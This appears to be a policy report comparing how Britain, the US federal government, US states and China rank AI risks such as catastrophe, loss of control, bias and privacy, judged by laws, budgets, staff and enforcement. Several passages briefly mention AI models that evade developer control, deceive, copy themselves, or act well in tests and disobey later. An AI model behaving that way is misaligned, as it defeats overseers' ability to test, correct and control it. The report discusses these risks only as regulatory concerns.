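Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, also told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". This is only partly right, because Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, points out that the institute had looked at how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services, and had invited grant applications on those subjects. Meyer also thought the institute had stopped focusing on AI running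 out of control, but Kyle's letter, written ten days later, suggests otherwise. In it, Kyle cited the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* on the possibility of danger from the models themselves, and said the country must not ignore this. The institute therefore kept loss of control in its remit but dropped bias.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" and said the narrower remit could leave a range of harms unaddressed. He said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for them. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI altogether.

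Kyle's letter doesn't really answer him, because neither a scheme that helps developers find remedies for bias nor an assurance programme can investigate an employer. Meyer asked the government who would monitor bias now, but it had not replied by the time he published.

British law had already made other bodies responsible for privacy and discrimination. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law and can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A 2025 law provides for an Information Commission to replace the office. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate suspected breaches of the Equality Act 2010, which covers discrimination, but it cannot fine anyone, and a rejected job applicant who alleges discrimination normally has to take her own case to an employment tribunal. Al-Maamari adds two regulators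 with narrower fields, the Financial Conduct Authority for AI in finance and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency for medical devices.

The change of remit left all these powers intact, so nobody lost a legal right. But some of Britain's best AI testers no longer look for bias. The government could make up for much of this loss by having the institute test a hiring program whenever the equality regulator asked.

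Kyle published no comparison of the harm from bias with the harm from weapons. Meyer reads the change as an attempt to align with President Donald Trump. Trump's vice president, JD Vance, had told the Paris summit that week that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. The timing makes Meyer's reading plausible, but it is only circumstantial evidence. A better justification than the one Kyle offered is that privacy and discrimination each already had a regulator with legal powers, while no regulator was testing whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent.

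### American federal priorities

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 had sections on safety and security, privacy, civil rights, consumers and workers. Its strongest requirement for AI companies concerned safety. Developers of the most powerful models had to report their test results to the government. The order addressed discrimination mainly by telling agencies to write guidance and use the laws they already had.

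Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), he called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". In April 2025 he told federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a practice disadvantages a group without anyone intending it. Biased hiring software usually discriminates this way. That July, his administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's risk framework.

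The American AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, changed its name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it would study "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). His examples didn't include biased hiring, which is at least as demonstrable as an AI-assisted chemical attack. CIO Dive quotes him complaining that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". That is a political objection to the old institute, and he didn't estimate which risks were largest.

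The administration's position shifted in 2026, a change Mondaq attributes to systems such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. In May CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) adds that the centre had renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. On 2 June Trump signed an order on advanced AI that he had postponed in May over worries about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

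The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a review in several steps:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
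3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose partners who get early access, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order states that the section does not authorise compulsory licensing. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consultative role. The designation depends entirely on cyber capability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing biological viruses would not qualify. The order therefore sets priorities within AI safety as well as between safety and other goals.

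The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sees the scheme as part of a continuing shift from AI safety, meaning aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. It warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the dangers. A presidential memorandum three days later did ask for AI that is "steerable, and controllable", but only for systems that national security bodies adopt. By September the White House had not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

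CAISI has little influence over any of this. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, while Britain's institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. No AI company or federal agency has to listen to CAISI. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. When OpenAI and Anthropic described the testing of three recent models, they listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds AI safety work, so the article's sympathies are unsurprising, but these facts don't depend on them.

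The government nonetheless imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, the Anthropic decision came out of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and CAISI's tests had little effect on it. Existing law also shaped the result, because export controls let officials block a model they consider a security threat but not one that underrates women's job applications.

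On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and six technology leaders signed a document he posted. The new term has the same legal definition as the old one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*), so the order changed no priorities. Vance used the occasion to say that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

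By late 2026 the federal government was putting cyber capabilities first, relying mostly on voluntary cooperation to control them, and giving discrimination less prominence than in 2023. Congress could change this. A bill before the House Science Committee (2026) would establish the centre in law and, Transformer reports, authorise $20 million for it. Another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would require developers to evaluate certain models before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service.

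Politics explains the 2025 reversal better than any comparison of risks does, since nothing happened in January 2025 to make discrimination less harmful. The June 2026 order is a partial exception, because an administration that disliked regulation changed course when models showed new abilities, but only to address the threat those abilities posed to computer networks.

### State laws on catastrophe and discrimination

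American states have passed both kinds of law. The table shows where the main ones stood in early December 2026.

| State measure | Main concern | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophes involving frontier models | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophes involving frontier models | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Automated decisions about people | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
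| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Automated decisions about people | Main duties begin on 1 January 2027 |
| California's civil rights rules for employers | Discrimination at work | In force since 1 October 2025 |

SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. The biased hiring in the earlier example cost $1 billion, but it would not count because the damage came from thousands of separate rejections. The 2026 Delphi study used a much higher threshold of a million deaths.

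California's law requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they assess and limit these risks. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers, and a violation can cost a company up to $1 million. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The New York act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. AI Law Tracker, a compliance website, lists it as taking effect in January 2027.

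These two laws apply to a handful of companies, and officials can enforce them before anyone is hurt. Laws on automated decisions apply to thousands of employers, lenders and landlords. A state needs a few highly specialised staff to enforce the first kind and many ordinary investigators to enforce the second, so equal budgets would not mean equal priority.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a law replacing the Act. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the new deadline for compliance.

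Colorado's new law relies mainly on notices to the people affected, which in effect puts transparency ahead of preventing bias. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) calls this a refinement because the law focuses more on the real outcomes of AI systems than on the technology. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the law removed many important safety and testing requirements. EPIC's criticism is more persuasive on bias, because an applicant can learn from a notice that a program was used in rejecting her, but not whether it rejects women more often.

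Colorado's attorney general published draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The drafts keep the January start date, but a covering letter says that enforcement will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise does not bind anyone later, and he wants the duties to start at least a year after the final rules appear. EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that xAI's lawsuit had suspended enforcement, but the case is a poor guide to what will happen in January because it challenged the 2024 law and the new law's duties had not yet begun.

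California divides the regulation of automated decisions between two bodies. The state's privacy agency made rules for technology that wholly or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. From January 2027, businesses already using it must tell people in advance, explain on request how it reached a decision and often let them opt out. A program that only advises a manager falls outside the rules if the manager knows how to interpret its output, really considers the case and has the power to decide differently. The state's Civil Rights Council confirmed that the existing ban on discrimination at work covers automated systems. Employers must keep records related to these systems for four years, which could help a rejected applicant prove discrimination.

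California's legislature passed the safety law, while the privacy agency and the Civil Rights Council used rule-making powers they already had. The state did not arrive at this arrangement by comparing catastrophic risk with bias. The advantage is that a campaign against one set of rules leaves the others in place, but nobody has to ask whether the state spends too much on one risk and too little on another.

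### Attempts to override the states

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. In December 2025, Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, and objected that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

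On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the law the FTC singled out. EPIC replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to cancel state laws. EPIC campaigns for such laws, but its legal point is serious because neither an executive order nor a policy statement is an act of Congress. At the end of November 2026, none of the main federal attempts to override state AI laws had become a statute.

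Federal pressure can still change a state's law without a court victory. Colorado weakened its law while the Justice Department was suing the state. The suit was probably not the only cause, since Colorado had already postponed the law in 2025 after businesses objected.

Proposals in Congress would affect different state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft in June that would have overridden certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Transformer reports that the draft's preemption clause was too broad for most Democrats. Obernolte and Trahan's later, narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve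 general laws, protections for children and rules for organisations that use AI.

The executive branch has therefore mostly attacked a law against discrimination, but this bill would mostly affect laws meant to prevent catastrophes, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which largely require developers to be transparent and report incidents. Colorado's and California's rules for employers would be more likely to survive, though Broadband Breakfast asks what would happen if courts interpreted "developer" broadly.

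Trahan now wants the federal rules to be a minimum, so that states could keep stricter ones. Someone would then have to decide which law is stricter. If the federal law required reports within 24 hours but imposed no fines, and a state allowed 72 hours but could fine a company $1 million, a judge could reasonably call either one stricter. Democrats take control of the House of Representatives in January 2027, which improves the chances of Trahan's version there.

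### How China orders the risks

China's central government can impose one order of priorities on many agencies at once. Seven of them, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. Article 4 begins with rules on content, which require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid material that incites people to subvert state power, harms national unity or promotes terrorism, violence or obscenity. It then covers, in order, discrimination, intellectual property and fair competition, other people's rights (including privacy), and transparency and accuracy.

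The order of a list is weak evidence of priority, but one Chinese standard gives numbers for similar categories. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, issued by the government's cybersecurity standards committee in February 2024, names 31 risks. It sets a minimum number of test questions for each and recommends a minimum number of filter keywords for some.

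| Category | Risks named | Test questions per risk | Keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "core socialist values" | 8 | 50 | 200 |
| Discriminatory content | 9 | 50 | 100 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | None set |
| Violations of other people's rights, including privacy | 7 | 20 | None set |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | None set |

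Forbidden political content came first, but discrimination was close behind and had as many test questions per risk. The discrimination questions cover only what a chatbot writes, such as insults to an ethnic group or a religion, so a company could pass every test and still sell a hiring program that rejects women.

Privacy ranks low in the table partly because a separate law covers it. China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair and forbids companies from charging some customers unreasonably different prices. People can demand an explanation of an automated decision that seriously affects them and can refuse one made by a machine alone. Fines can reach 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover. But the law restrains companies far more than the state, whose agencies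 can process personal data without consent when their legal duties require it. Al-Maamari reports that scholars are concerned about privacy and civil liberties under the Chinese model.

Loss of control came last in these texts, at least as a legal duty. The 2024 requirements directed companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to its possible use in making malware and biological or chemical weapons, but set no test questions on these risks. In September 2025 the second version of the official *AI Safety Governance Framework* made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework is only guidance, so a company that ignores it does not face the penalties it would for publishing banned political content.

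The triggers for official scrutiny also differ. In Europe, extra duties apply to models trained with a great deal of computing power, while in the United States the NSA looks at cyber capability. China's 2023 measures require services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they would not cover a dangerous model kept inside a laboratory.

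Political priorities and existing powers explain most of this ordering. The Cyberspace Administration already used registration and content controls to police the internet before it regulated AI. Those tools suit a chatbot that might criticise the Communist Party, but they are much less suitable for a model that behaves well during tests and disobeys later, because a keyword filter cannot detect a plan that the model never writes down.

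## Checking priorities against what governments do

An outsider can judge how a government ranks AI risks by looking at the texts it produces, the money it spends, the people it employs and the cases it brings. Texts are the easiest evidence to collect, but writing about a risk takes little commitment. A minister can call AI discrimination a top priority and still give the equality regulator no money to examine hiring software. Budgets show what a government will pay for, although a privacy regulator's budget also covers work unrelated to AI, such as lost laptops and nuisance calls. Staff numbers show how many people are available, but not whether anyone acts on their advice. Enforcement is the most direct evidence of action, but an agency can bring cases only under the laws it enforces, and a case may take years.

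Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* why texts alone are a poor guide. A statute can create a duty but leave the details to later rules. Voluntary guidance can describe good practice more fully than a law but carry no penalty. Whether either has any effect depends on the mandate and budget of the body responsible.

### A map of more than 1,000 documents

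The MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET have mapped laws, bills, standards and other governance documents from AGORA, an archive that CSET runs, to the 24 risks in the MIT repository. For the pilot, described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents. The April 2026 update, announced in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), covers over 1,000.

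In the update, more documents covered attacks on AI systems than covered any other risk. Governance failure, unreliability, loss of privacy and lack of transparency came next. The fewest documents covered AI welfare, followed by interactions between AI agents, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power and environmental harm. Discrimination and misalignment were in neither group.

These results are weak evidence about the world as a whole, because most of the documents are American government proposals in English, and most of those are federal. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also found that the model tends to mark a document as covering a risk when the text contains language about governance, which affects the "Governance failure" category most. In the notes to an earlier version, the *AI Governance Map*, the Initiative warned that the model interpreted this category too poorly for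 anyone to rely on the category's high ranking.

Over-crediting distorts the counts for rare risks most. Suppose the model wrongly credits 5 per cent of the documents that don't address a risk. In a set of 1,000 documents, a risk that 400 address would be counted in 430, while a risk that only 10 address would be counted in about 60.

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) add in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that commercial language models' results vary with the model and the wording of the prompt. A government that wanted to use such a map should have people reread a random sample of documents for each risk, including some that the model marked as not covering it. The project already does spot-checks, and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *The MIT AI Governance Map* describes systematic validation as still under way.

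### What 684 American documents cover

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) narrows the archive to 684 federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. It counts how many mention each risk and how many of those set out specific measures against it, typically in a paragraph or more. The table shows 13 of the 24 risks.

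| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39% | 107 |
| Unreliability | 261 | 38% | 71 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 37% | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 24% | 72 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 112 | 16% | 48 |
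| False information | 91 | 13% | 25 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 84 | 12% | 32 |
| Misalignment | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Power centralization | 21 | 3% | 1 |

The ranking depends on whether one counts all the documents that mention a risk or only those that contain detailed measures on it. Twice as many documents mention attacks on AI systems as mention transparency, but almost the same number contain detailed measures on each. Far more documents mention privacy than weapons, but the two are level on detailed measures. For every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention it go into detail. Fairly few documents mention discrimination, but 43 per cent of those go into detail, compared with 26 per cent for privacy.

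The choice of categories affects these counts too. Bias is split across two rows, and a single category for it would contain between 87 and 171 documents, depending on how many mention both. At the upper end, it would have almost as many documents as privacy.

Hung and colleagues warn that a low count does not show that a risk lacks regulation, because AGORA leaves out most general laws. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids an employer to discriminate by race or sex whether a manager or a program makes the decision, but it never mentions AI. Congress may have written less about biased hiring because the law already covers it. Hardly any older law deals with software that pursues its own goals, so this explanation is much weaker for misalignment, and a low count is more worrying for new risks like this than for older ones.

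The study also counts a bill that never passed the same as a law or a major executive order. CSET lists 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, so most of the 684 documents probably never became law. These federal documents span six years and three presidential terms, so the counts don't show the priorities of any one administration. They probably include Biden's 2023 order, even though Trump rescinded it, while Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI came too late to be included.

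### Why a mismatch with the experts proves little

Four of the five risks that the Delphi experts rated most severe appear in fewer than a fifth of the documents. The exception, competitive dynamics, appears in 37 per cent. That figure may be misleading, because a text urging America to win the AI race uses much of the same vocabulary as one warning against racing, and only 41 of the 251 documents describe detailed measures. Only one document describes detailed measures on power centralization, which the experts ranked fourth.

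Congress should not necessarily write more about the risks experts fear most, because the experts estimated how dangerous each risk is, not how much a new rule would reduce it. Some risks also need fewer documents than others, since one law could cover every frontier developer, while biased decisions occur in many industries. Competition law may already limit the concentration of power. The experts could also be wrong, or their estimates could be right for the world as a whole, where the United States is only one of many governments.

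Hung and colleagues make a similar comparison for sectors of the economy. They put the experts' rating of how vulnerable a sector is to a risk on a scale from 0 to 1, then subtract the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector. The experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, which converts to 1, and 20 per cent of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the gap is 0.8. Closing this gap completely would require every document on fraud to mention finance, even one about fake images of politicians. Finance has the largest overall gap of any sector. The researchers accept that the two quantities are not really comparable and use the gaps only to rank sectors. Several of them also ran the Delphi study, so this is not an independent check on its findings.

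A mismatch is best used to decide what to investigate. An official who noticed the gap for finance could ask the banking regulator whether its fraud rules cover scams that use a cloned voice to persuade a customer to transfer her savings. If they do, the government doesn't need a new law to address the gap.

### Budgets

Spending is a better guide to priorities than text because money spent on one thing can't be spent on another. The table compares bodies that work on frontier AI with some that handle discrimination or privacy. The figures for the last three bodies are older and cover all their work, most of which has nothing to do with AI.

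| Body | Main work | Money or staff | Part that concerns AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI testing centre (US) | Testing frontier models | $10 million a year | All |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Testing and research on frontier models | About $80 million a year | All |
| AI Office (EU) | General-purpose models and other AI policy | 140 staff | All, with 40 people on AI safety |
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (US) | Discrimination at work | $455 million in 2024 | Unknown |
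| Equality and Human Rights Commission (UK) | Discrimination and human rights | About £17 million in 2024 | Unknown |
| Information Commissioner's Office (UK) | Data protection and freedom of information | About 1,000 staff in 2024 | Unknown |

The American testing centre is the former CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts its budget at $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer estimated a higher $15 million, but its estimate implies a similar budget for the British institute.

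These totals don't show whether the United States spends more on AI discrimination or on testing frontier models. The employment commission's budget is 45 times CAISI's, but it covers all discrimination at work. If more than 2.2 per cent of it goes on cases involving AI, the American government spends more on AI discrimination than on testing, even before counting other civil rights agencies.

Britain is easier to judge. The AI Security Institute's budget is more than three times the entire budget of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which covers much more than AI. Other British bodies, including the Information Commissioner's Office, do some work on bias, but it would take a lot of such work to close the gap. The gap doesn't show that Britain has the balance wrong, because testing frontier models is expensive and another million pounds might achieve more at either the institute or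 the commission.

Outside money complicates the comparison. OpenAI has pledged £5.6 million to the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control, and Microsoft is also contributing, according to the UK government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Counting all the project's money as public spending would therefore overstate the government's commitment. The institute also describes more than £15 million in grants, which pay for researchers elsewhere rather than its own testers.

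An American budget figure may also be only an authorisation, which permits spending but doesn't provide the money. Congress has to appropriate the money separately, and that amount can be much smaller. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte's bill to put the federal AI security centre into law would authorise $20 million a year, twice the centre's 2026 appropriation. Obernolte called this insufficient for the centre's responsibilities. He proposed $100 million and an end to the cap on how many technical experts it could hire, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers.

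### Staff

A government can change its priorities by reassigning a few people, without changing a law or a budget. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the Trump administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which houses the centre.

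Three people who work near the president may have more influence than thirty in a distant office, so this may not be the loss for the centre that a headcount would suggest. According to ABC News, critics feared that politics would affect the centre's findings, while others thought that being close to Trump could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre also had no permanent leader, because the man who replaced its dismissed director had resigned after a few months.

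Staff numbers therefore need to be read alongside what the employees have the power to do. A tester who can delay a dangerous model counts for more than one who can only write a confidential memo, and a discrimination investigator who can demand a company's hiring records counts for more than one who can only ask for them.

### Enforcement by type of harm

Agencies seldom sort their AI cases by type of harm, so a comparison has to rely on examples. In privacy, the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million in 2024 for building a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet. In discrimination, the online tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 after the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission accused it of using software that automatically rejected more than 200 older applicants. That is no more than about $1,800 per applicant. In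 safety, the European inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic had not led to a fine by early December 2026.

Privacy ranks first and safety last by the size of these penalties, mostly because of what each law allows. European privacy law bases fines on a company's turnover, American age discrimination law focuses on lost pay, and the AI Office had been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months. Some people would also not call the iTutorGroup software AI, because its rule was just an age cut-off of 55 for women and 60 for men.

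Case counts are hard to compare because the number of possible offenders differs so much. Suppose a privacy authority opens 100 cases among 20,000 companies that use AI, while a safety regulator opens two among ten frontier developers. The privacy authority has 50 times as many cases, but a frontier developer is 40 times as likely to face one as a company that uses AI. A falling number of cases can mean that companies have started to obey the law or that investigators have left the agency. To tell which, an outsider needs to know how many inspections the agency carried out and how many violations it found.

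Many texts also contain nothing to enforce. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scored 21 governance instruments on how they deal with each of 29 risks. A zero meant the instrument ignored the risk, and a three meant it contained both measures and a way to enforce them. The average was 0.64. Only 2 per cent of the scores, about 12 out of 609, were threes, and nearly all of those went to the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act. One person assigned the scores, and a three shows only that a rule is enforceable, not that it is good. An agency cannot bring a case under a text that contains no penalty, so a lack of cases may be the legislature's choice rather than the agency's.

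### Signs that a ranking needs revision

The clearest warning sign is a list of duties that grows faster than the staff. Suppose a law requires an agency to review 200 incident reports a year, each review takes three days, and the agency has one reviewer who works 220 days a year. The reviews would take 600 days, so she will finish about 73 of them. If she reviews reports in the order they arrive, the risk that companies report most often will take up the most time, regardless of its official ranking. The agency should ask for two more reviewers or decide openly which reports to leave unread.

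A ranking that never changes in light of evidence is also a bad sign. A regulator that ranked loss of control the same after the summer of 2026 as it did in 2024 might have good reasons, perhaps because it expected companies to fix their test environments. But it should be able to say which of its estimates it had reconsidered. A ranking that changes with each new minister, without new evidence, is equally suspect, and so is one that follows the news. Carvão and colleagues cite Sunstein's argument that regulators are prone to the same biases as everyone else, and that political salience can lead them to overreact to some dangers and neglect others.

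Promises that nobody checks are also a symptom. In September 2026 Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but according to ABC News his administration had not said how it would monitor them. The report contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash the cars themselves and publish the data. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISSI no longer published its assessments. Secrecy can be justified for a test that shows how to attack a power grid, but if a government publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it is doing any work on its top priority.

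### A workable review cycle

How often a government should review its ranking depends on what it can change. It can give an investigator a new case within a day, but legislation is slow. Hung and colleagues found federal measures that took more than a year to pass, one of them 664 days. By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5. At that pace, a developer could release six more models while one bill went through Congress. A reasonable timetable would be:

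- Every three months, officials compare new incidents, test results and complaints with the estimates behind the ranking, and reassign investigators if necessary.
- Once a year, before the budget, they publish money, staff, inspections and completed cases for each type of harm, and separate AI work from everything else.
- Every three years, they rank all the risks again with outside experts and members of the public, and propose changes to the law.

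Officials should decide in advance what would make them change their minds, and write it down so that bad news is harder to explain away. For example, they could commit to an immediate review if two developers in one year reported that a model had bypassed its controls, or if audits found that more than a tenth of large employers used biased hiring software. Britain's technology department, DSIT, already does something similar for other laws. In evidence to Parliament, it describes a framework that sets out evaluation questions and sources of evidence for every duty in an Act. It also plans to judge a cybersecurity bill partly by the number and cost of later attacks.

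Frequent reviews make staffing harder, because a discrimination lawyer cannot become a pathogen specialist in three months, and people leave agencies that keep changing their jobs. A regulator could avoid this by moving staff only when the expected benefit is large, say when an inspector would prevent at least twice as much harm in the new post. An error of 20 per cent in the estimates would then rarely lead it to move anyone. An audit office or another outside body should carry out the three-yearly review, since the officials who drew up a ranking have an incentive to find that it still holds.
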